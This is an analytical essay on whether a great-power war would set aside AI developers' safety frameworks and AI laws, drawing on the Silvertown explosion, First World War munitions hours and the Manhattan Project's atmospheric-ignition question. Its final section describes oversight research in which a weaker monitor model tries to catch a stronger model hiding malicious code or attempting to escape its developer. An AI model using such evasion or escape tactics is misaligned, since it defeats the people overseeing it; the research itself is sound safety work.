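# Whether War Would Override AI Developers' Safety Commitments and Domestic AI Rules

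## What a war could set aside, and how

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies on how they will test and safeguard those models. Governments have begun to regulate the same companies, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union build partly on the companies' own policies. These policies and laws address severe harms, such as AI help with biological weapons, or loss of control, in which operators cannot stop an AI system from pursuing aims they did not intend. Nobody yet knows whether the rules would last through a great-power war, meaning open, sustained fighting between major military powers such as the United States and China.

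The question matters mostly because the danger from AI and the danger of war may rise together, as two essays argue. If models posed little danger when war came, a country could suspend the tests and lose little. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that if AI systems automate scientific research, military technology would change very fast and some of the conditions that now keep the peace would disappear. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* adds that a country that expected its rival to be first to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) could have a self-interested reason to attack before that happened. On this account, other countries would much prefer a guarantee that the rival would share the benefits and leave them alone to risking nuclear war, but the rival has no credible way to give one.

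These arguments are about incentives, and the case for a pre-emptive attack holds only if leaders believe that superintelligence would decide who dominates whom. The worry doesn't depend on these arguments, because a war over territory that had nothing to do with AI would raise the same question if it broke out when a developer was about to train a dangerous model.

### Who makes the rules, and what they cover

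California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI models, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all frontier developers.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will require if it finds them. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains the logic of these frameworks. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In the paper's example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and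 releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can enforce it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a working framework of this kind. In it, Anthropic commits to maintaining protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. Classifiers are one kind of safeguard, a measure meant to prevent severe harm from a model. Other safeguards include pre-release tests, protection of the weights and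 a halt to training.

A usage restriction is a contract term that forbids a customer certain uses. *When the Guardrails Come Off* (Ryan, 2026) recounts the best-known example, Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Domestic AI law binds developers whether or not they agree to it. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days.

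### Refusing a use and refusing to deploy

Usage restrictions differ from safeguards, though the two are easy to confuse because the same company may hold to both and the same government may object to both. A usage restriction limits what a customer does with a model that works as intended, while a safeguard deals with whether the model is dangerous, who could steal it and whether anyone should have it yet. A company could adopt either without the other. It could refuse to let its model fly armed drones but release one that helps strangers build pathogens, or it could sell to every branch of the armed forces but hold back a model that failed its tests. Anthropic covers the two in separate documents, a Usage Policy and the Responsible Scaling Policy.

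Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that in February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, at about the time it was refusing the Pentagon's terms. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic would hold back an unsafe model in wartime, and the narrowed pledge is equally poor evidence that it would give way on autonomous weapons.

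The US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) has pressed on both usage restrictions and safety. In the Department of War's AI strategy memo (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and orders officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what its makers intended. The contract language concerns usage restrictions, while the statement about alignment concerns safety itself. That statement governs only what the department chooses to field, and it doesn't require any developer to skip a test.

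The line between usage restrictions and safeguards blurs when developers train models to refuse requests. A refusal may enforce a usage restriction (no help with choosing targets) or serve as a safeguard (no help with nerve agents), and training a model to refuse less can weaken both. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Pentagon documents point to a request for such a model and that the contract language is in dispute. The effect on safety would depend on which refusals were removed and for which users.

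### Six ways for a rule to give way

A legislature can repeal a rule, or a higher legislature can override it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI in May 2025. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China, but Congress did not enact it. Either step requires public votes, so this route is the easiest to notice and probably one of the slower ones.

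Nobody has to act for an exemption to apply in wartime, because the rule never covered the exempt activity. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident, but it excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Lawmakers settle such exemptions through ordinary peacetime bargaining; the California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists new exemptions among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. An exemption that covers a small part of a developer's work in peacetime could cover most of it in a war, with no change to the statute.

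With a waiver, the rule applies but an official lifts it. Hegseth's memo set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, which the department imposes on itself without Congress having written them into law. His list of things that hold up new systems includes testing and certification. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes Hegseth promising a "wartime approach" to people and policies in the way. No great-power war was under way at the time, so a government can evidently create a body with the power to waive rules, and instruct officials to weigh risks as in wartime, before such a war begins.

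Under compulsion, a government orders a company to supply, change or hand over something against its will, and the legal order overrides the company's own policy. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Short of an order, a government can punish a company for refusing. After Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a designation that, Ryan notes, officials normally apply to companies linked to foreign adversaries. These measures did not force Anthropic to supply anything.

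A company can also drop a rule on its own. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now commits to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors. It explained that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a war, those others would presumably include an enemy's laboratories.

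The version history in Anthropic (2026) shows nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, including the current text. The number alone proves little, since several changes were minor and one gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside reviews. But it shows how easily a company can revise a promise made to itself. California's law makes this somewhat harder by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer may still make the change, and it could cite the war as its justification.

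The sixth route is non-enforcement, where the rule remains law but nobody applies it. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that the state attorney general enforces SB 53's civil penalties. If the attorney general brought no cases during a war, the law would have little force. This route is the hardest to detect from outside, and secrecy makes it harder. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for classified military networks and says its terms reflect concerns similar to Anthropic's. But as Ryan observes, the public cannot independently check whether those terms work in practice.

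### Rules that hold, and rules that tighten

A rule may also survive a war unchanged. Commanders have their own reasons to dislike a weapon that behaves unpredictably, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) acknowledges that fighting could make leaders more cautious about new systems, because a failure in battle can be militarily and politically ruinous. The paper also notes that the pressure to cut corners on safety exists only to the extent that safety work slows deployment or makes systems less capable.

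Officials may also demand more safeguards. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called the weaponization of AI models concerning and said companies were responsible for preventing it (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Two months later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the White House and AI companies working on safety measures in secret. Neither episode took place in a great-power war, but both fit what one would expect of a government with a capable enemy. Such a government would badly want to prevent the theft of model weights, and could impose strict security on a developer while rushing it through its tests for loss of control. One safeguard may therefore get stronger as another disappears, so asking whether "safety" survives a war is too coarse.

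### Why a great-power war is a different test

Rivalry already affects policy in peacetime. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and finds it among both officials and companies. Abiri thinks the belief is wrong on its own terms, partly because leads in AI vanish quickly. The measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But for predicting wartime behavior, whether people in power accept the argument matters more than whether it is sound.

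Limited wars are a closer test but still a weak one. On 28 February 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic, the United States and Israel launched major strikes on Iran, and Anthropic later said in its lawsuit that the Department of War had used its tools in the attack. American officials were deciding about AI suppliers and about combat at the same time. But Iran had no AI developer near the frontier and could not threaten the United States with defeat. The case for accepting a risky model would be strongest in a war with China, because American leaders would face an enemy with advanced AI and could believe that a few months' delay might decide the outcome.

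Research on smaller wars is only partly useful here. Kempkey and colleagues describe how such wars might lead governments to field poorly aligned systems, give them more authority and notice failures too late. This could happen only if the warring parties first acquired highly capable AI, which the United States and China would have from the first day. Kempkey and colleagues consider the link between war and loss of control the most speculative part of their work, and they decline to quantify it because there is little direct evidence of how conflict affects the risk. Companies have had safety frameworks only since 2023, and no two great powers have gone to war with each other since then.

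### Five questions to put to each case

Military urgency has come into conflict with other kinds of safety rules before, in explosives factories, nuclear plants and military medicine. Those cases differ a good deal from AI and from one another, but asking the same five questions about each makes them comparable.

1. What rule was at stake? It may have been a statute, a regulation, a contract term or a company's own practice. If a government overrode a supplier's objection to how it meant to use a product, that says little about whether it would have skipped the product's safety tests.
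2. Who decided? A manager who works beside the hazard, an official who answers only for output and a court may all weigh the same danger differently.
3. By what legal route? The answer may be any of the six above, or several in sequence, as when a company gives way voluntarily because it expects an order.
4. Who was told of the risk? Workers, neighbors, soldiers and legislators cannot object to a danger they have never heard of, and wartime secrecy gives officials a ready reason not to tell them.
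5. Did the rule return afterward? A waiver with an end date lapses unless someone renews it, whereas a repealed law needs a fresh vote, and a company that has rewritten its own framework restores the old text only if it wants to. Ryan, drawing on three decades of work in fragile and post-conflict countries, writes that emergency powers outlast emergencies. Hegseth's memo gives no date on which the power to waive expires.

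## Silvertown, 1915–1917: a company's safety objection overruled

In the spring of 1915 Britain was making too few artillery shells, and many of those it made failed to explode. Historic England (2017) describes how this "Shell Scandal" led to a new Ministry of Munitions, which looked for factories it could convert quickly. The army filled most of its shells with amatol, usually four parts ammonium nitrate to one part TNT. Crude TNT came from several British and American factories, and its purity varied so much that it had to be refined to a common standard first.

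That job fell to Lord Moulton, who headed the government's explosives supply. Greenwich Industrial History's *Silvertown Explosion* (2019) reprints an account by H.A. Humphrey, who built plants for Moulton. Humphrey judged the best pre-war process useless in wartime, because it needed extreme care and only unskilled workers were available. Two chemists on loan from the chemical company Brunner Mond devised a more suitable one. On 5 June 1915 officials called the company to a conference, where it agreed to convert part of its works at Silvertown, in east London's docklands. Production began that September. According to The History of London's *The Silvertown Explosion*, 63 workers in three shifts purified 70 tons of TNT a week, unpacking the crude material by hand and loading it into a large melting pot.

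### Who objected, and what overruled them

The company objected to the location. Rows of workers' houses stood 200 yards away, and neighboring businesses stored oil, creosote, flour and wood. According to a centenary article in The Conversation, 3,000 people lived nearby. The article quotes a history that Brunner Mond published in 1923, in which the company says it "strongly expressed" its reluctance to do such dangerous work in a crowded district but consented because the need was so urgent. The Newham Recorder, a local newspaper, reports that the company's chief chemist, Francis Freeth, warned of a catastrophe sooner or later and that the ministry thought the risk worth taking.

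Brunner Mond had good reason to stress its reluctance by 1923, six years after the plant blew up. Humphrey mentions only the trade the company gave up by converting the works. But even if the company exaggerated its resistance, Moulton knew of the danger to civilians, and later explained that "we could see no other way of obtaining purifying works within the time".

Accounts differ on whether the government forced the company to make TNT. London Museum's *Silvertown 1917* says the plant was ordered to do so, and The Conversation describes the works as "effectively requisitioned", but neither names a statute or an order. Humphrey, who was closest to the events, wrote that the company agreed. The best evidence for an agreement is a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1919), which shows that the government paid Brunner Mond £185,000 for its lost premises "in pursuance of a contract". Parliament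 had given the government wide powers over private factories in March 1915, by amending the Defence of the Realm Act, and the directors may have consented knowing that officials could compel them. American officials could now use the Defense Production Act for the same purpose.

No safety law stood in the way either. The Explosives Act of 1875 imposed planning and safety rules on explosives factories, but TNT had been exempt since 1910 because it is fairly stable and explodes only under great heat or pressure, so nobody had to waive the rules in 1915. That year an explosion at a TNT plant in Ardeer, Scotland, killed one person, and the investigating committee recommended ending the exemption. The government ignored the advice, and the peacetime exemption went on to cover the Silvertown plant, which handled 70 tons of TNT a week in the middle of London.

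Moulton's defense rested on time pressure, and it weakened as the war went on. In November 1915 Brunner Mond and Humphrey began building a central purification plant at Gadbrook in Cheshire, made of steel and concrete and spread along a quarter of a mile for safety. Humphrey's account, as reprinted, dates the plant's first output to February 1918, but according to other histories it was running before the explosion. If they are right, the government kept Silvertown running after it had a safer alternative.

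### The explosion and the inquiry

Just before seven in the evening on 19 January 1917, fire broke out on the upper levels of the building, where workers melted the TNT. A few minutes later 53 tons exploded. The blast killed 73 people, injured hundreds, left 600 families homeless and damaged an estimated 70,000 properties. Historic England's *Memorial in Silvertown, East London* lists 16 staff and 53 local residents among the dead, which seems to omit four people who died later in hospital. A leaflet of the time describes residents standing at their doors to watch the fire, unaware of the danger.

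The official inquiry heard from 36 experts and witnesses. It could not establish how the fire began, because the two workers nearest the melting pot had died, but it listed 29 earlier fires or accidental detonations involving TNT. London Museum reports that the inquiry also found the site totally unsuitable and the company negligent. Three weeks before the explosion, a government inspector had found metal tools, which can strike sparks, inside the TNT building and TNT lying on the floor around a hopper. The company had objected to the danger in 1915 but was managing it badly by the end of 1916, so a developer's protest against a risky order would be weak evidence that it would carry out the order carefully.

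The government published a summary of the inquiry's conclusions but kept the report itself secret. In April 1917 Worthington Evans, the ministry's parliamentary secretary, told the House of Commons that publishing the full text would give information to the enemy, according to Hansard (1917). That reason was plausible during the war, but the report stayed secret until 1957. A week after Evans's statement, an MP asked which official had been responsible for precautions at the factory. Evans replied, in another exchange in Hansard (1917), that the emergency had compelled the government to use every possible facility and that some were "unavoidably in centres of population".

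The state also bore most of the financial loss, which the auditor-general put at £1.8 million. Hansard (1919) shows £1,043,161 going to large factories nearby, £14,534 to the injured and £15,900 to relatives of the dead, about £220 for each person killed. Because its contract covered the premises, Brunner Mond had less financial reason than an ordinary owner to worry about losing them.

The inquiry recommended bringing TNT under the Explosives Act. The ministry did so in August 1917, but only after a second TNT factory, at Hooley Hill near Manchester, had exploded and killed more than 40 people. From then on, any new TNT factory needed a license, which required safety checks. The government thus imposed a rule during the war that it had not applied in the last years of peace.

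### Factory hours

Limits on working hours had a different history under the same ministry. When the war broke out, the government suspended them in plants making war material. Weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men, and some worked more than 100, according to the economist John Pencavel in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014). Sunday work came back, and the government lifted a ban on night work for women.

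In September 1915, the month Silvertown began purifying TNT, the minister of munitions appointed a Health of Munition Workers Committee, which included doctors and Home Office factory officials, to advise on fatigue, hours and anything else that affected workers' health and efficiency. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917) reprints the committee's early papers for American readers. In the first, from November 1915, the committee called working without a weekly rest day "a profound mistake" that did not increase output. In January 1916 it recommended that men work no more than 65 to 67 hours a week and that women return to the normal legal limit of 60. It called the belief that long hours mean high output a "baseless assumption".

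The committee then had the physiologist H.M. Vernon measure output. He took hours and production from factory records, and the workers did not know they were being studied. The best working week was at most 56 hours for men doing very heavy labor, about 60 for moderately heavy labor and about 64 for light work such as tending semiautomatic machines. *The Day's Work*, a 1919 newspaper article in Papers Past, gives before-and-after figures. After their hours were cut, men shaping fuse parts by hand produced 39 percent more per hour and 21 percent more per week. Women turning fuse parts on lathes went from 66 hours of actual work a week to about 49, and their weekly output rose by 15 percent.

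Comparisons of this kind can pick up other changes in a factory, and Pencavel's reanalysis gives a more modest result. It pools 122 weekly observations on four groups of workers, about 210 people in all, at one large factory in the Midlands. Pencavel fitted a curve in two pieces, where H is the hours worked in a week:

- below 49 hours, output = a + b(H − 24)
- from 49 hours, output = A + B(H − 49) + C(H − 49)²

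The number 24 is the length in hours of the shortest week in the data. Below 49 hours, output was proportional to time worked. The two pieces have to meet at 49 hours with the same slope, and C is negative, so above 49 hours output rose more and more slowly, peaked at about 63 hours and then fell. A quadratic curve is symmetrical around its peak, so a 70-hour week yields about as much as a 56-hour one.

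Pencavel also found that, for the same number of hours, a week without a rest day produced about ten percent less. On these estimates, six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days. The figures for the longest weeks are the least certain, because few observations lie beyond the peak in output. Separate data on 43 women showed no slowdown, though most of them worked fewer than 49 hours. The data may, however, understate the damage, because workers whom long hours had made ill were absent and so not counted.

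In September 1916 the Home Office put the committee's recommendations into effect by general order. The committee had argued that shorter hours would leave total output unchanged, so it was not asking the ministry to accept fewer shells for the sake of workers' health. Its final report, in 1918, said that even its earlier limits on hours were too high. The committee had also warned that competition made it hard for one employer to cut hours alone, so the government might have to restrict hours at all the munitions plants it controlled. Anthropic made a similar point about competitors in 2026, when it narrowed its promise to pause. The ministry could solve this problem for British factories because it had authority over all of them, but no American agency could bind an enemy's AI laboratories.

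The committee disliked night work for women and thought it bad for sleep and digestion, but accepted it as unavoidable for the rest of the war. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industrial Efficiency and Fatigue in British Munition Factories* (1917) reports that workers who alternated between day and night shifts produced about as much at night as by day. So although the committee pressed for limits where long hours wasted effort, it tolerated a practice it considered harmful when output didn't suffer.

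### Why hours recovered and the siting did not

Fatigue showed up in the wage records every week, and it reduced the supply of shells to the ministry that wanted them. At Silvertown, officials could not have seen the danger in the output figures, because the plant produced its 70 tons a week whether or not the site was safe. The danger became visible only when the plant exploded, and most of the people killed were neighbors who had no say in the decision.

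A simpler explanation is that shortening hours required no sacrifice, while moving the TNT did. In June 1915 the ministry urgently needed purified TNT, and insisting on a safer site would have meant waiting longer for it. This probably explains the choice of site, but it doesn't explain the metal tools or the TNT on the floor, which the company could have dealt with cheaply, or the government's refusal to end the exemption after Ardeer. Cheap precautions lapsed too, which fits the idea that people neglect a danger when it doesn't affect the day's production.

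If the same thing happened with AI, a government at war would keep the tests that catch a model failing at its military tasks, because commanders would notice those failures. It would be more likely to drop safeguards against losing control of a model or against it helping strangers build weapons, because a model could do useful work every day without showing signs of either danger.

Two examples can suggest this pattern but not establish it. They share a country, a war and a ministry, which removes some of the usual objections to comparing historical cases. But the danger at Silvertown was rare, expensive to avoid by moving the plant, and fell mainly on outsiders, and one case cannot show which of these factors mattered most. Munition workers also had unions, which agreed in March 1915 to suspend their rules restricting output only after the government promised to make contractors restore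 them when the war ended. The residents of Silvertown had no comparable bargain. Rare dangers are also not always neglected in wartime. The chemical company DuPont kept its safety margins when it built reactors for the atomic bomb project in the Second World War.

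## The Manhattan Project and the risk of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, three years before the first atomic test, some of the physicists planning the bomb wondered whether it might start a nuclear reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. They found that the reaction would die out, with a wide margin. The test, code-named Trinity, is therefore a less alarming example than people who fear an AI race suggest when they cite it, as they sometimes do, as a case in which scientists gambled with everyone's life to win a war. But the physicists had less experimental support for the margin than some of them later implied, and they seem to have settled the matter among themselves.

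### Teller's question

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of plutonium. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, also releases energy, but nuclei repel one another and fuse readily only at very high temperatures. In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller took up the idea, which eventually led to the hydrogen bomb, and presented it in July 1942 to a small group at Berkeley led by Robert Oppenheimer. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber among those present. Teller asked whether a bomb that could ignite deuterium might also ignite the nitrogen in the air.

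Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the project and was the leading expert on how hot gases lose energy as radiation. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that they met in the summer of 1942 at Compton's vacation house on a Michigan lake and agreed that they needed more experiments. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the meeting a year later, but 1942 fits better with the discussions at Berkeley.

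Bethe, who had worked out the fusion reactions that power the sun, meanwhile did his own calculation. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Bethe said that Teller was soon convinced, and that Oppenheimer was too when he got back from seeing Compton.

### The energy balance in LA-602

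The fullest account of the physics is LA-602, a secret report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946 at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. A reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it, so they calculated and compared the two rates.

They considered the collision of two nitrogen-14 nuclei the most dangerous reaction. At worst it produces magnesium and a fast helium nucleus, called an alpha particle, and releases 17.7 MeV (million electron volts, a unit of energy suited to single nuclei). Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV, and that two nuclei reacted whenever they touched. The energy gained per second by each nitrogen nucleus is then

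G = ½ N⟨σv⟩Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimeter of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and Q is the 17.7 MeV. The cross section σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is the speed at which they approach, and the brackets mean an average over all the speeds found at a given temperature. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. The physicists ran the sum twice, once with a constant cross section and once with a smaller one at low energies, where repulsion keeps most nuclei apart.

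The reaction also loses energy through radiation. The fusion products share their energy with other nuclei first and with electrons more slowly. The electrons then give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the energy escapes because air is transparent to those X-rays. The report's "safety factor" is L/G, where L is the rate of this loss and G is the rate of energy gain. The reaction dies out wherever the factor is above 1.

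The factor shrinks as the air gets hotter. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes the report's "disquieting" result that it falls to about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV. That result rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke write that a bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, and that at this temperature nitrogen nuclei hardly ever get close enough to fuse.

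A small pocket of very hot air would not have been enough to ignite the atmosphere either. The alpha particles would travel about 57 meters before giving up their energy, so the bomb would have to heat a sphere of roughly that radius. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take about a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb, and the report assumed that at most one percent of a bomb's energy could go into the heating. According to a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters, whereas Trinity's plutonium core weighed about six kilograms. In a fireball that large, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with the escaping X-rays, which would widen the safety margin further.

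The report ended with less certainty, because it could not rule out some more complicated kind of burning. It added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred meters might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

### What the physicists knew before the test

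The Trinity test took place on 16 July 1945, thirteen months before the date on LA-602, so the report cannot have been the basis for approving the test. Before the test, the project had Bethe's estimate and further calculations by Konopinski, which Bethe thought much better than his own. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote up the problem in 1943, though historians know that paper only from references to it.

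The Manhattan Project had better evidence for how much energy the fireball would lose than for how much fusion would add. Wiescher reports that secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame gave the project a basis for estimating how much energy the fireball would radiate away. But the project had no measurements of fusion between nitrogen nuclei, and Wiescher and Langanke conclude that the physicists could not yet rule out ignition. Teller made a similar point in an October 1945 letter to Fermi, writing that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions in July had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make the earlier test sound riskier.

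Bethe dismissed the risk more firmly over the years. Soon after the war, according to Time magazine, he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In 1976 he wrote that it was "simply impossible", and in 1991 he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said the matter had been absolutely clear before Trinity. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reprints, suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the subject and was playing down the doubts of 1945.

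Some people at the test site were less sure than Bethe. Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues understood as a joke. But when the flash lasted much longer than he expected, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, first thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Those who hadn't done the calculations were mostly relying on the judgment of the men who had, and who had good grounds for confidence.

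Later work supported the calculations. In 1951, before the first full hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the analysis from first principles, and it reached essentially the same conclusion. Researchers at Oak Ridge then built an accelerator, measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei, and found it less likely than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium as they contain and an explosion of about 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever exploded. Wiescher and Langanke reviewed the evidence in 2024 and found no reason to reopen the question.

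### Compton's three in a million

The project is often said to have accepted a specific risk of destroying the world. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. By her account, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the risk of vaporizing the earth was more than about three in a million, and calculations put the risk slightly lower.

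The reported probability has changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is ten times Buck's figure and about 90 times Horgan's, though it calls the story apocryphal.

There are good reasons to doubt it. Nautilus points out that many of Compton's quotations in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of an interview took place. Bethe thought Buck, who had no scientific training, had misunderstood Compton, and he said Compton had never seen the calculations. When the radiation physicist H.C. Dudley revived the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was not a matter of probabilities.

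On this last point the surviving physics supports Bethe. LA-602 compares two rates and finds that one always exceeds the other. No step in it produces a figure like three in a million. A probability can enter only through the chance that the argument itself is wrong:

P(ignition) = P(sound) × P(ignition if sound) + P(flawed) × P(ignition if flawed)

If the argument is sound, the first term is zero, so the whole risk comes from the second. If there was a one in a thousand chance that the argument had a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance that the danger was real given such a flaw, the risk would be one in a million. Those inputs are invented, and no known document from the project contains estimates of them.

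Flaws of this kind do occur. Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024) quotes Wiescher as saying the physicists overlooked that neutrons from the bomb would turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon. That omission had no bearing on ignition. A more serious one occurred in 1954, when the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb neglected a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with two and a half times the force they had predicted. Trinity had a far larger margin for error, but calling ignition "simply impossible" ignores the possibility of a mistake in the calculations.

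### Who decided, and against which enemy

No law or safety rule covered the ignition of the atmosphere, so nobody had to waive one. A handful of physicists raised the danger, examined it and dismissed it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* that they were more worried than they later admitted. He found no sign that they had told civilian leaders about the danger. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, knew of it by the night of the test at the latest, since he recalled being annoyed by Fermi's bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite. Secrecy lasted well into the 1950s. Alexander Zucker, who made the measurements at Oak Ridge, later said that nobody had told him directly why the government wanted them.

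In Germany, Hitler did hear of a similar fear. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the prospect. According to Nautilus, however, Germany's pursuit of the bomb was half-hearted because its scientists doubted they could deliver one in time to affect the war.

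In Buck's article, Compton says it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But Germany had surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test, so Nazi rule was no longer the alternative, and nobody in Washington expected a Japanese atomic bomb. Yet the work sped up, and Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to save time than after the German surrender. The war with Japan was still going on, and President Truman wanted a result before he negotiated with Stalin at the Potsdam conference, which opened the day after the test.

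Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its effort, he asked to leave. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on grounds of conscience, though his reasons had nothing to do with igniting the atmosphere. He later wrote that many colleagues stayed because they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, and that others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. By then the project had acquired new purposes and could continue without the German threat. Wartime AI measures aimed at a rival's program could likewise outlast that program.

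### Fallout

The Trinity test was much more likely to spread radioactive fallout over inhabited land than to ignite the atmosphere. Two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned of the fallout risk in the weeks before the test. The army posted radiation monitors in the surrounding area and kept soldiers and trucks ready to evacuate people. The test director also delayed the test for an hour and a half because of bad weather. But the army did not warn residents, and it evacuated nobody even though fallout reached ranches and towns. The public statement afterward described the explosion as an accident at an ammunition store.

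Five days later the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, told Groves that the site was too small for another such test and recommended a site with no population within 150 miles. Reines reexamined the subject in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb* because officials wanted to know whether they could hold further tests without endangering American lives and property. Despite Warren's advice, the government began testing in Nevada, about 65 miles from Las Vegas, in January 1951, during the Korean War.

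The same people handled the risks of ignition and fallout, and they were stricter about ignition, possibly because it would have killed them and their families along with everyone else. The fallout landed mostly on ranchers who did not know there was a test. The neighbors at Silvertown had also not been told about the danger they faced. But practical difficulty may explain the difference just as well. Checking whether the atmosphere could ignite took some of a few theorists' time, while a more remote site or a public warning would have threatened the test's schedule or secrecy.

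### A "Compton constant" for AI

Engels and colleagues call the probability that a very powerful AI system escapes human control the "Compton constant", after Compton. Their co-author Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate it before they build superintelligence. The analogy assumes that a developer could calculate the risk of losing control in roughly the way Bethe and Konopinski calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

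The paper makes a start with games in which a weaker model, the Guard, tries to stop a stronger one, the Houdini. In one game the Houdini hides a malicious function in a computer program and the Guard inspects the code. In another the Houdini plays an AI trying to break out of the company that built it. The researchers give each model a rating for each role, as in chess, so that the Guard's chance of winning is

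p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

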